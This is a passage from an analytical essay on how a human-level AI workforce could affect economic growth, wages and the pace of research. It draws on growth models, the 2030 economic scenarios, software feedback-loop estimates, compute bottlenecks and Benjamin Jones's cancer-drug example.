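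Copying a finished program is easier than improving it. In November 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, responded to AI-assisted rewrites of curl in Rust. He wrote that his project had fixed a little over 200 bugs in just over three weeks and that none of the rewrites had those fixes, and he asked whether they would keep up (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Large teams of AI agents can already replace years of skilled work when people have decided what to build, the job can be divided into parts, and a machine can check the result. Much paid work meets some of these conditions, but much less meets all three. Nobody has yet shown that a large team of agents can make up for lacking an idea the work requires.

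### Where human-level AI ends

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is the hardest case to classify because it combines numbers and speed with higher intelligence. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy can use a computer as a remote employee would and work on its own for hours, days or weeks. The copies can do unrelated tasks or work together, though slow software or physical processes may limit them. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate.

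The AI copies would exceed ordinary human level in quality as well as in speed and numbers. A Nobel-winning chemist is rarely also a leading programmer and an extremely good novelist, and no one has ever surpassed the laureates in most fields at once. Copies only slightly better than the best specialist in each field would still do work that human specialists could recognise and follow, but copies that were much better would be superintelligent in every sense Bostrom described.

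The useful boundary between human-level AI and superintelligence is therefore how well a single worker can think when it has as much time as it needs. AI is still human-level if the best specialists could do the same work and check it, even if that took them a hundred years. It is superintelligent if, in nearly every field, they couldn't do so however long they had. From here on, "superintelligence" has this narrower meaning, so a workforce can be enormous and very fast without being superintelligent.

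| Case | Speed and numbers | Quality of each worker's thinking | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million average engineers | Ordinary speed, very large numbers | Ordinary professional | Human-level |
| One skilled mind at 100 times speed | Very fast, one worker | Skilled professional | Human-level |
| Hanson's ems | Typically 1,000 times human speed, very large numbers | The most productive people | Human-level |
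| Patel's automated firm | Very large numbers | The best people, but the central model may go beyond them | Human-level at first |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | 10 to 100 times human speed, millions of copies | Better than the best people in most fields | On the boundary |

Patel's firm could cross the boundary into superintelligence without anyone planning it. He imagines a company like Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI executive alone, and that executive would also keep absorbing what every copy had learned. Bostrom expected something similar on a larger scale. He thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a human-level workforce that was large and fast enough could develop a system that thinks better than any of its members.

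## What cheap AI labour does to economic growth and wages

An AI workforce that doubles every year can change the economy only if the extra workers keep producing something people want. That is the fourth premise. Economists examine it with a production function, a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. A common one is

Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65

Y is yearly output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour, and A is the technology that turns the two into output. The exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to capital and labour.

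If a country doubles its capital but not its population, output rises by a factor of 2^0.35, or about 27%, because there are no extra people to use the extra machines. The next doubling also adds 27% but costs twice as much. If AI workers can replace people, the country can double its labour too. Output then doubles, and investors can keep doubling both without running short of workers.

### Growth from investment alone

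Once people can buy labour, AI workers are a form of capital, so let K include them. If a country saves a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by sY − δK. Output is now proportional to capital, so both grow at the same rate:

growth = s × (Y/K) − δ

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put the American capital stock at 3.5 times yearly output, so each dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year. With a 20% saving rate and their 5% depreciation rate, growth would be 0.7% a year. Explosive growth would require each dollar of capital to produce $1.75 a year, six times as much. For that, AI would have to be both cheap and able to replace workers.

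Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated how output depends on the price of an AI worker. They used a labour share of 0.7 and American figures for 2019: $20 trillion of output, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers. If investors split their money between AI workers and other capital to maximise growth, output per dollar of capital is 1,262 × c^(−0.7), where c is the price of an AI worker in dollars. Their best guess for c was $15,000, based on Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power and the chip prices of the time. Using his higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second would raise c to $150,000.

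They treated depreciation as negligible, but their price is based on a chip lasting three years. If a third of the AI workforce and 5% of everything else wear out each year, average depreciation is about 25%. The table is based on the country saving 20% of its output.

| Price of an AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth before depreciation | Growth after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
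| $150,000 | $0.30 | 6% | −19% |
| $15,000 | $1.51 | 30% | 5% |
| $1,500 | $7.55 | 151% | 126% |

In the first case, AI workers would wear out faster than the country could replace them, so people would still do most of the work. In the second, growth would be fast but far from explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu note that with depreciation of 30%, a country would have to save about 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done, to reach explosive growth.

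The rewrite of Bun gives a rough idea of today's price. At $220 per day of human work, three years of 250 working days each would cost $165,000, which is close to the first case. That price includes Anthropic's profit and comes from a project that suited AI unusually well. But the price of such work would reach the third case in about three years if it fell nearly fivefold a year, the slower rate that Emberson and Roodman found. Work that needs a robot would cost more.

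### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

They also argue that AI workers could produce new ideas, which would raise A and so the output of all the other workers. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating if doubling capital and AI labour together raised output by more than about 60%. In the production function above, doubling both raises output by 100%. They also point out that a quick burst of automation could raise output so much within a few years that growth would be explosive, even if it later slowed down.

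Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections and give rough odds that each would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The gains are too tempting; England's bans on exporting its industrial machines failed | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or machinery will run short | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land roughly a hundredfold | 10–33% |
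| Automation will be too slow | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth would speed up towards the end | 10–33% |
| Companies won't trust AI to behave as intended | This leaves some tasks to people, but the gains elsewhere could still be very large | 10–33% |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past errors have been small, and agencies would adapt | 10–33% |
| Research will be harder than expected | More AI workers can raise output without new ideas | 1–10% |
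| People will prefer human-made goods | They would have to feel this way about a very large share of goods | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let people manufacture labour | 1–10% |
| Physics limits growth | The economy is still very far from these limits | 1–10% |

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, provided AI can do nearly all human work. If the objections were independent and each had a chance of success in the middle of its range, the chance that all of them failed would be only 24%. But Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to succeed or fail together, because AI workers good enough to get around one shortage would probably get around others.

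This is a judgment about how the objections are related, and nobody has tested their models at such growth rates. China's economy grew by around 15% in its fastest years of catching up with richer countries, half the rate required for explosive growth. The estimate also covers the whole century, so it gives little guidance about the next decade.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Erdil and Besiroglu take the price of an AI worker as given. In practice it depends on how much people invest in chips and software, and that depends on how much AI workers earn. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this loop in three parts:

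1. Investment buys chips, factories, data centres and research. Together they produce "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute used for inference determines how many AI workers can do them.
3. People, AI workers and other capital produce output. Some of it goes back into AI, and the loop starts again.

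The model assumes that a single planner chooses the level of investment that maximizes people's consumption over time. Several things slow the planner down. Building capacity faster costs more, energy is limited, computers produce heat, and some inputs, such as land, can't grow at all. Tasks that AI can't yet do also hold back the rest of the economy.

Users of the model can change how much the remaining human tasks limit output, how quickly research produces results and how much compute full automation requires. They can assume that displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. They can also make the planner uncertain whether AI will work, which should reduce investment, or make the planner undervalue research.

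Some simplifications in *GATE*, such as leaving out productivity gains from research outside AI, probably slow growth in the model. Others probably speed it up. The list of tasks is fixed, so no new work for people appears, and the model ignores the possibility that manual tasks are harder to automate than office work. It also assumes a planner with perfect foresight, who invests more confidently than real companies would. *GATE* is useful for seeing how these assumptions interact, but any growth path it produces depends on how much compute full automation would need, which nobody knows.

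### How bottlenecks limit output

The calculations for the three prices assumed that AI workers could do everything people do. If they can't, the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck, as code review did for programmers.

The formula used earlier for software development, known as the constant-elasticity formula, also works for a whole economy. Its general form is

Y = (f × H^ρ + (1 − f) × X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

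H is the input to tasks that only people can do, X is the input to tasks AI can do, and f is the weight of the human tasks. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If ρ is negative, plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose human tasks have a weight of 20%, ρ is −1, and H and X both start at 1. If H stays at 1, output is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/X).

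| AI labour (X) | Output | Share of income going to human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.57 | 71% |
| 100 | 4.81 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% |

Output can only rise fivefold, however many AI workers there are. Nearly all spending goes to the tasks humans still do, because everything else has become so cheap. This is called the Baumol effect. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives the example of farming, which fell from 90% of output to 0.8% because machines made food cheap.

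The fivefold limit assumes that nobody moves into the human tasks. If everyone whose work AI has taken over moves into them, five times as many people do them and the limit rises to 25-fold. In general, the limit is f^(1/ρ) if people stay where they are and f^((1−ρ)/ρ) if they move. With ρ = −3, the exponent from software development, the two limits would be 1.7-fold and 8.5-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu think exponents that low are unlikely for the whole economy, because studies of capital and labour suggest values between about −1.2 and −0.14. But those studies measure how easily machines replace labour in general, which may be a poor guide to how easily the tasks AI does can replace those left to humans.

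A limited rise in output counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly enough. At 30% a year, output grows fivefold in about six years and 25-fold in a little over twelve. If either rise took forty years, growth would never be explosive. The rise could still be transformative, since living standards in the advanced economies have risen only about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution.

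The limit also rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, and people move to the remaining tasks. With ρ at −1, going from 50% human tasks to 49% raises the limit by 4%, while going from 2% to 1% raises it fourfold. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu reply that slow automation would still end in very fast growth. Their argument holds only if AI can eventually do those last tasks.

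### Charles Jones on weak links

The growth economist Charles Jones has become more cautious about how quickly this would happen. In 2024 he used 10% annual growth as a thought experiment about advanced AI. According to *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), in a model he has since built with Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% above its ordinary path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. This adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth over the 40 years. Tasks in the model depend on one another, so the ones people still do, which improve slowly, limit the gains from all the others.

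Jones also calculates that unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The constant-elasticity formula gives the same result if everything other than cognitive labour has a weight of two thirds and ρ is −1. An economy growing at 2% a year takes about 20 years to grow that much.

This is a serious problem for the scenario, because chips supply only cognitive labour. But the calculation holds the other two thirds of the economy fixed, including capital, which investors would increase as output rose. Office workers could also move into physical jobs, and robots might eventually do some of those. If cognitive AI workers helped bring about any of these changes, they could raise output by more than 50%. Without such changes, AI would fall well short of being transformative.

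Inference Magazine built its own model, which also accounts for the cost of AI systems and for differences between industries. The magazine expects AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the low end because of bottlenecks.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less. He estimates that over ten years AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.55%, and GDP by at most 0.90%. These are totals for the decade, not yearly rates.

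His method adds up the savings on each task, weighted by how much the economy spends on it. Korinek and colleagues' version of the calculation is

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of those tasks done with AI × saving on each

Their most modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.7%, slightly above Acemoglu's limit. Their most extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. The same formula gives a result 20 times larger when AI affects more tasks, companies use it more widely and it saves more each time. Most of the disagreement is about how capable AI will be and how quickly employers will adopt it.

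The formula has weaknesses when applied to very capable AI. It is an approximation that works best for small changes, and it leaves out the extra capital people build when investment pays better. In the extreme scenario, productivity rises by 13% but GDP rises by 32%, largely because of this extra capital. Acemoglu also leaves out any effect of AI on science, because he does not expect large advances there within ten years. His estimate may be right for the next decade, but only if human-level AI workers don't arrive in large numbers during that time.

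### Wages when employers can buy a worker

An employer who can buy an AI worker won't pay a person more for the same work than the AI worker costs to use. That cost depends on the AI worker's price and on what investors could earn by investing the money elsewhere.

Erdil and Besiroglu's figures can be used to estimate wages if AI workers vastly outnumber people. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, which here includes AI workers, and each dollar of capital would earn what it produces in a year. If an AI worker cost $15,000, each dollar would earn about $1.51 a year. The AI worker would therefore bring in about $23,000 a year, and a person doing the same work could earn no more than that. The wage would be about $45,000 if an AI worker cost $150,000, and about $11,000 if it cost $1,500. For comparison, the same figures imply average pay of about $78,000 in 2019.

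If the technology and the price of AI workers stayed the same, so would these wages, however fast output grew. The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar conclusion in work that Agrawal and colleagues summarise in their introduction to the NBER volume. In his analysis, human wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, much as the wages of Hanson's ems do, and labour's share of income approaches zero even if people still have jobs.

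Wages could be much higher if some work stayed human. In the 20% example, unlimited AI labour raises the pay of each person in the human tasks 25-fold, because they receive nearly all of an output that has grown fivefold. Everyone else would earn that much too if they could move into those tasks, but otherwise most people would be left competing with AI workers. So a bottleneck that slows growth can be very good for wages, but only if the scarce input is human labour. If land or chips are scarce, their owners get the money instead.

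How fast automation happens matters as well. Korinek and Suh's model, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), has AI taking over tasks while investors build capital that makes the remaining human work more productive. Automation pulls wages down and the new capital pushes them up. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes this as a race, and wages can fall if automation gets too far ahead, even if some tasks always stay human. The model's four scenarios have very different results:

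- If automation continues at its usual pace, output grows about 2% a year and total wages grow almost as fast.
- If AI can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes only 5 years, wages collapse after about 3.
- If AI takes over many tasks at once and then progress slows, wages collapse but later recover, as investors build enough capital to make labour scarce again.

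In Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the economist Daniel Susskind says automation might never be complete, because people may prefer human artists, teachers and psychologists, or feel that a human should make decisions in medicine and politics. This would protect wages in those jobs while the preference lasted. He accepts that the preference might weaken as AI improves.

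### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' model, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, follows the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions. It divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and everyone else. In the model, AI directly affects only the first group. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which corresponds to the exponent of −1 in the 20% example.

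| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other work, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
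| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Even in the extreme scenario, growth of 15.4% a year is only about half the rate that counts as explosive, though it would double income per person every five years. Electricians and care workers do well because AI can't do their jobs and demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer. Cognitive workers lose pay or their jobs, and many struggle to move into other occupations.

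Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would be without AI, because the economy is 32% larger but labour gets 45% of it instead of 60%. Capital owners receive nearly all of the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have had without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

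The results for wages depend heavily on how quickly investors can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI. It is 9.2% lower if capital responds much more slowly, and 30.1% higher if investors can add as much capital as they like without pushing up its cost. This fits Korinek and Suh's account of a race between automation and capital.

Unemployment also depends on how far pay can fall. If the pay of cognitive workers could fall freely, it would drop by 42% and hardly any of them would lose their jobs. If it could barely fall, unemployment among them would reach 24%.

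The model probably understates how much a large AI workforce could increase growth, because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics and most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. It could also understate the damage to workers, because it leaves out the effect of job losses on demand. If people who lose their jobs spend less, other companies may cut jobs too.

The three scenarios cover most of the range of economists' forecasts. The modest one is close to the estimates of Acemoglu and the OECD. The substantial one matches 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies of about 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The extreme one is comparable to studies of AI that can do nearly all human work, including *GATE*.

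In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it, then put each respondent's answers into the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time.

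AI has had little visible effect on employment so far, but current data can't show which of the three scenarios is closest to the truth, because they give almost the same results until 2027.

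## Automated research without runaway self-improvement

Since the Industrial Revolution, better technology has done more to raise incomes than extra machines and buildings have. Growth models that rely on investment alone leave this out. So the second half of the fourth premise is that more AI labour must keep producing discoveries as well as goods.

### A century of progress in a decade

The best-known calculation comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI systems doing research will more likely than not produce as much technological progress in under ten years as the world made in the last hundred. If the years from 1925 to 2025 had passed ten times faster, about 200 days would have separated the discovery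 of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb.

Human research effort grows about 4% a year. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, was growing 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling 10-fold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold, so companies could run 25 times as many copies each year.

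They call this 600 times faster than human growth, comparing yearly growth of 2,400% with 4%. Measured by doubling time, AI effort grows about 80 times faster, doubling in 11 weeks while human effort takes about 18 years.

None of this matters much until AI contributes as much to the world's research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades and perhaps much sooner. Their conservative case begins at that point and assumes that developers can't make training runs any larger and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Every year, better algorithms still let the same chips run 2.5 times as many AI researchers, and the computing power for running them doubles. AI research effort therefore grows 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.

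To turn effort into progress, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. Both exponents describe diminishing returns:

- The 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. A hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster.
- The −2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. It comes from economists' estimates for 1930 to 2015, when the number of researchers grew much faster than technology did.

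If effort grows 4% a year, technology improves 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times faster takes 21.5 times as much effort straight away, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort must then grow 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years this comes to about 620 times the original effort, and MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that effort would have to double roughly every year. (Solving the equation for steady growth gives a slightly higher figure, 2.2-fold a year.)

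| Yearly growth in research effort | Growth over ten years | Ordinary progress achieved in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04-fold (human researchers) | 1.5-fold | 10 years |
| 1.5-fold | 58-fold | About 36 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | About 80 years |
| 5-fold (the conservative case) | 10 million-fold | About 280 years |
| 25-fold (the 2025 rate) | 100 trillion-fold | About 660 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the conservative case at more than 300 years of progress in a decade, slightly more than solving the equation directly gives. Both figures leave a lot of room for error. If algorithms stopped improving and only computing power doubled, the decade would still bring about 80 years of progress. Duplication also matters less than one might expect. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the other exponent adjusted to fit the same history, the conservative case still gives about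 220 years.

The assumption about chips is less conservative than it looks. Computing power that doubles every year for a decade grows a thousandfold. Even if chips keep getting cheaper at their recent rate, yearly spending on them would have to grow about 19-fold. That increase again depends on AI having already made the economy much larger.

### Whether more thinking is enough

The equation also treats research as if it were all thinking, when it also needs laboratories, equipment and people or robots to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a shortage of these would slow research down, though the size of the estimated slowdown depends on the formula used.

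One version replaces S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. The weights come from American data, in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. Even if P doesn't grow at all for ten years, the conservative case still gives about 170 years of progress, because in this formula enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a less favourable version, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace of progress. After a ten million-fold increase, technology would be improving 13 times as fast as at the start. The pace over the decade would average only about 7 times the starting pace, giving 70 years of progress, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear under this version.

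So the result depends most on whether extra thinking keeps producing progress when the physical side of research doesn't grow with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons to think that it does:

- Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation need few physical experiments, so they could advance enough to make up for slower fields.
- When experiments are scarce, AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. They could also go back over old data.
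- AI researchers could train for far longer than a human lifetime and become experts in many fields at once.

To be cautious, they allow for physical limits by raising the required growth in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in the conservative case. But this allowance only works if physical shortages increase the effort that progress requires. If shortages cap progress instead, no amount of extra thinking would be enough.

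### When AI improves its own software

The conservative case assumes that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. It would do so in a software feedback loop, in which automated researchers find better algorithms. The same chips could then run more or better automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. If this loop accelerated, automated research would lead towards superintelligence, whereas if it died down, the result would be a lasting speed-up.

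Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the difference between automated research and runaway self-improvement with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to reach it. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

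If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third just over one. The doublings keep getting faster, and in theory there would be infinitely many within eight months. In practice, physical limits would eventually end this acceleration.

In general, whether the loop accelerates depends on a number usually written r, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the loop accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

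The table shows what this means on a fixed stock of chips, if the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for software to improve 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 930 days |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 300 days |
| 1 | The same | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 105 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 73 days |

Even a loop that gradually slows can therefore bring a lot of progress in its first year. Eth and Davidson compare the gain at r = 0.7 to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems as of 2025, which came partly from using more chips.

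The studies estimate r from periods when people did the research. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to allow for improvements these studies miss, such as better ways of using a finished model, and their best guess is 1 to 4.

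But researchers in those periods also had more computing power every year. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Eth and Davidson cut their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario with a fixed stock of chips. The threshold of 1 is twice the bottom of that range and half the top, so we can't tell from this evidence which side of it the true value is on. Another limitation is that the image recognition study measured how efficiently systems could be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power each one needs to run.

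The stock of chips probably won't be fixed, and that makes values below 1 more interesting than the word "fizzle" suggests. Suppose the computing power available for research doubles every year. If r is below 1, the AI research workforce settles into steady growth of

1 / (1 − r) doublings a year

At r = 0.5, it doubles twice a year, growing 4-fold, with chips and software contributing equally. At r = 0.7, it grows about 10-fold. Growth is much faster than chips alone would allow, but it doesn't keep accelerating, and it slows down when chip production does. The 5-fold growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case would correspond to an r of about 0.57. This range is the most favourable for the human-level scenario because research speeds up a great deal without a runaway loop. The superintelligence scenarios usually start from an r above 1.

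### Scarce chips for experiments

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI researchers can keep making discoveries, given enough of them. Many machine-learning researchers would object that nobody can tell whether an algorithm works without testing it, which requires chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines this objection using the constant-elasticity formula. He gives equal weights to two inputs, AI researchers and computing power, and holds computing power fixed.

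| AI researchers, compared with today's research effort | Speed of progress if ρ = −0.2 | Speed of progress if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 6 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | 5.7 times |

With an exponent of −0.2, adding researchers could make progress at most about 30 times faster. Epoch AI, which had raised the objection, pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies an exponent of −0.4 and so a limit of about 6 times. Under the lowest estimates from other studies of labour and capital, the pace could not double.

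Davidson thinks AI research is less constrained than this. The studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so applying them to a millionfold change is a very long extrapolation. Over longer periods, companies also reorganise to make better use of whatever they have plenty of. He finds it implausible that unlimited, perfectly intelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could find bugs before a test starts, stop unpromising tests early and learn from smaller ones.

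His strongest point is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments close to the size of the largest models that the world's chips can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter.

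That reply is good but incomplete. Eth and Davidson point out elsewhere that growing computing power may have let researchers find easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no new scales to explore, and the remaining improvements could be much harder to find.

Davidson also argues that the studies are about the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter. Only part of this argument applies to a workforce limited to human level. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Copying makes that possible without any system surpassing the best people, but the rest of the argument depends on superintelligence.

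Davidson gives an overall chance of 10% to 40% that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. The human-level scenario requires far less software progress. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months. Even at the lower limit of about 6 times today's pace, efficiency would double about once a month until ideas became harder to find.

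### How many researchers can work at once

Duplicated work, like a limited supply of chips, could leave extra researchers with nothing useful to do. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but a laboratory that doubles its staff may just make the same discovery twice, and the second copy is worthless. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that growth models allow for some duplication, as the exponent of 0.75 does, but still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed.

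He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. The factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers joined the team. The engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, but somebody has to build it first.

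Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work. Once AI has automated research, there are three possibilities:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference, and the usual condition for an accelerating loop holds.
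- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without end, but later and more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automated research can raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Under the third possibility, the human-level scenario has a lasting speed-up even if r is above 1. An r below 1 still rules out a runaway loop on fixed inputs, but historical estimates above 1 are no longer enough to settle whether one would occur.

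Trammell expects the limit to jump sharply when AI takes over from people, because copies need no training and can easily share results. After that, someone has to keep raising it, and the number of AI researchers may grow faster than the limit does. He also notes that today's copies are too alike. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

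The rewrite of Bun showed that better organisation can raise the limit, since its 64 agents could work together only after Sumner had reorganised them. But nobody knows by how much. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, for the same length of time. This would measure the limit directly, as the number at which extra agents stop helping.

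Some research can't be divided up because each experiment depends on the last. If a project needs twelve month-long training runs in sequence, it takes a year whether it has ten researchers or ten million. A larger workforce could only run more such projects side by side.

Eth and Davidson reply that training runs can become shorter. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a company can use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to finish sooner, which would cut the twelve runs to four months in total. If every generation of models trains faster than the last, training time delays an accelerating loop but doesn't prevent it. Better algorithms can speed up software experiments because those experiments are computations, but they don't make cells or patients respond any faster.

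### Returns to intelligence in a cancer laboratory

In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence". For any task, they should ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale". The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns this into a calculation. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked on weak links.)

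In his model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. The result depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others. For the last of these he mostly uses an exponent of −1, the same value as in the 20% example for the whole economy. With that exponent, the limit on progress has a simple form:

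greatest possible speed-up = 1 / u²

Here u is the share of the current research budget spent on work that AI can't improve. The limit applies even if AI does everything else instantly and for free.

About two thirds of research spending goes on people, and Jones treats the rest as spending on machines. If the machines became infinitely productive while people kept all their present tasks, u would be two thirds and research would go only 2.25 times faster. The limit would rise to 4 times faster if AI also took over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225 times faster if it took over 90% of them. These figures assume that all laboratory equipment, such as microscopes, improves without limit. The last column of the table uses the same formula but leaves the equipment unchanged.

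| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Greatest speed-up if all equipment also improves without limit | Greatest speed-up if equipment stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 2.25 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 6.25 times |
| 100% | No limit | 9 times |

Jones's example of designing a cancer drug shows why the last column matters. Researchers identify a mutation that causes cancer and work out the structure and function of the affected protein. They study how the cell modifies that protein, using instruments such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers. Then they look for a compound that blocks the protein without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people.

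AI has already greatly improved one of these steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take long laboratory work, and its developers won a Nobel Prize for it. But Jones says this alone has not sped up drug design very much, because the other steps remain.

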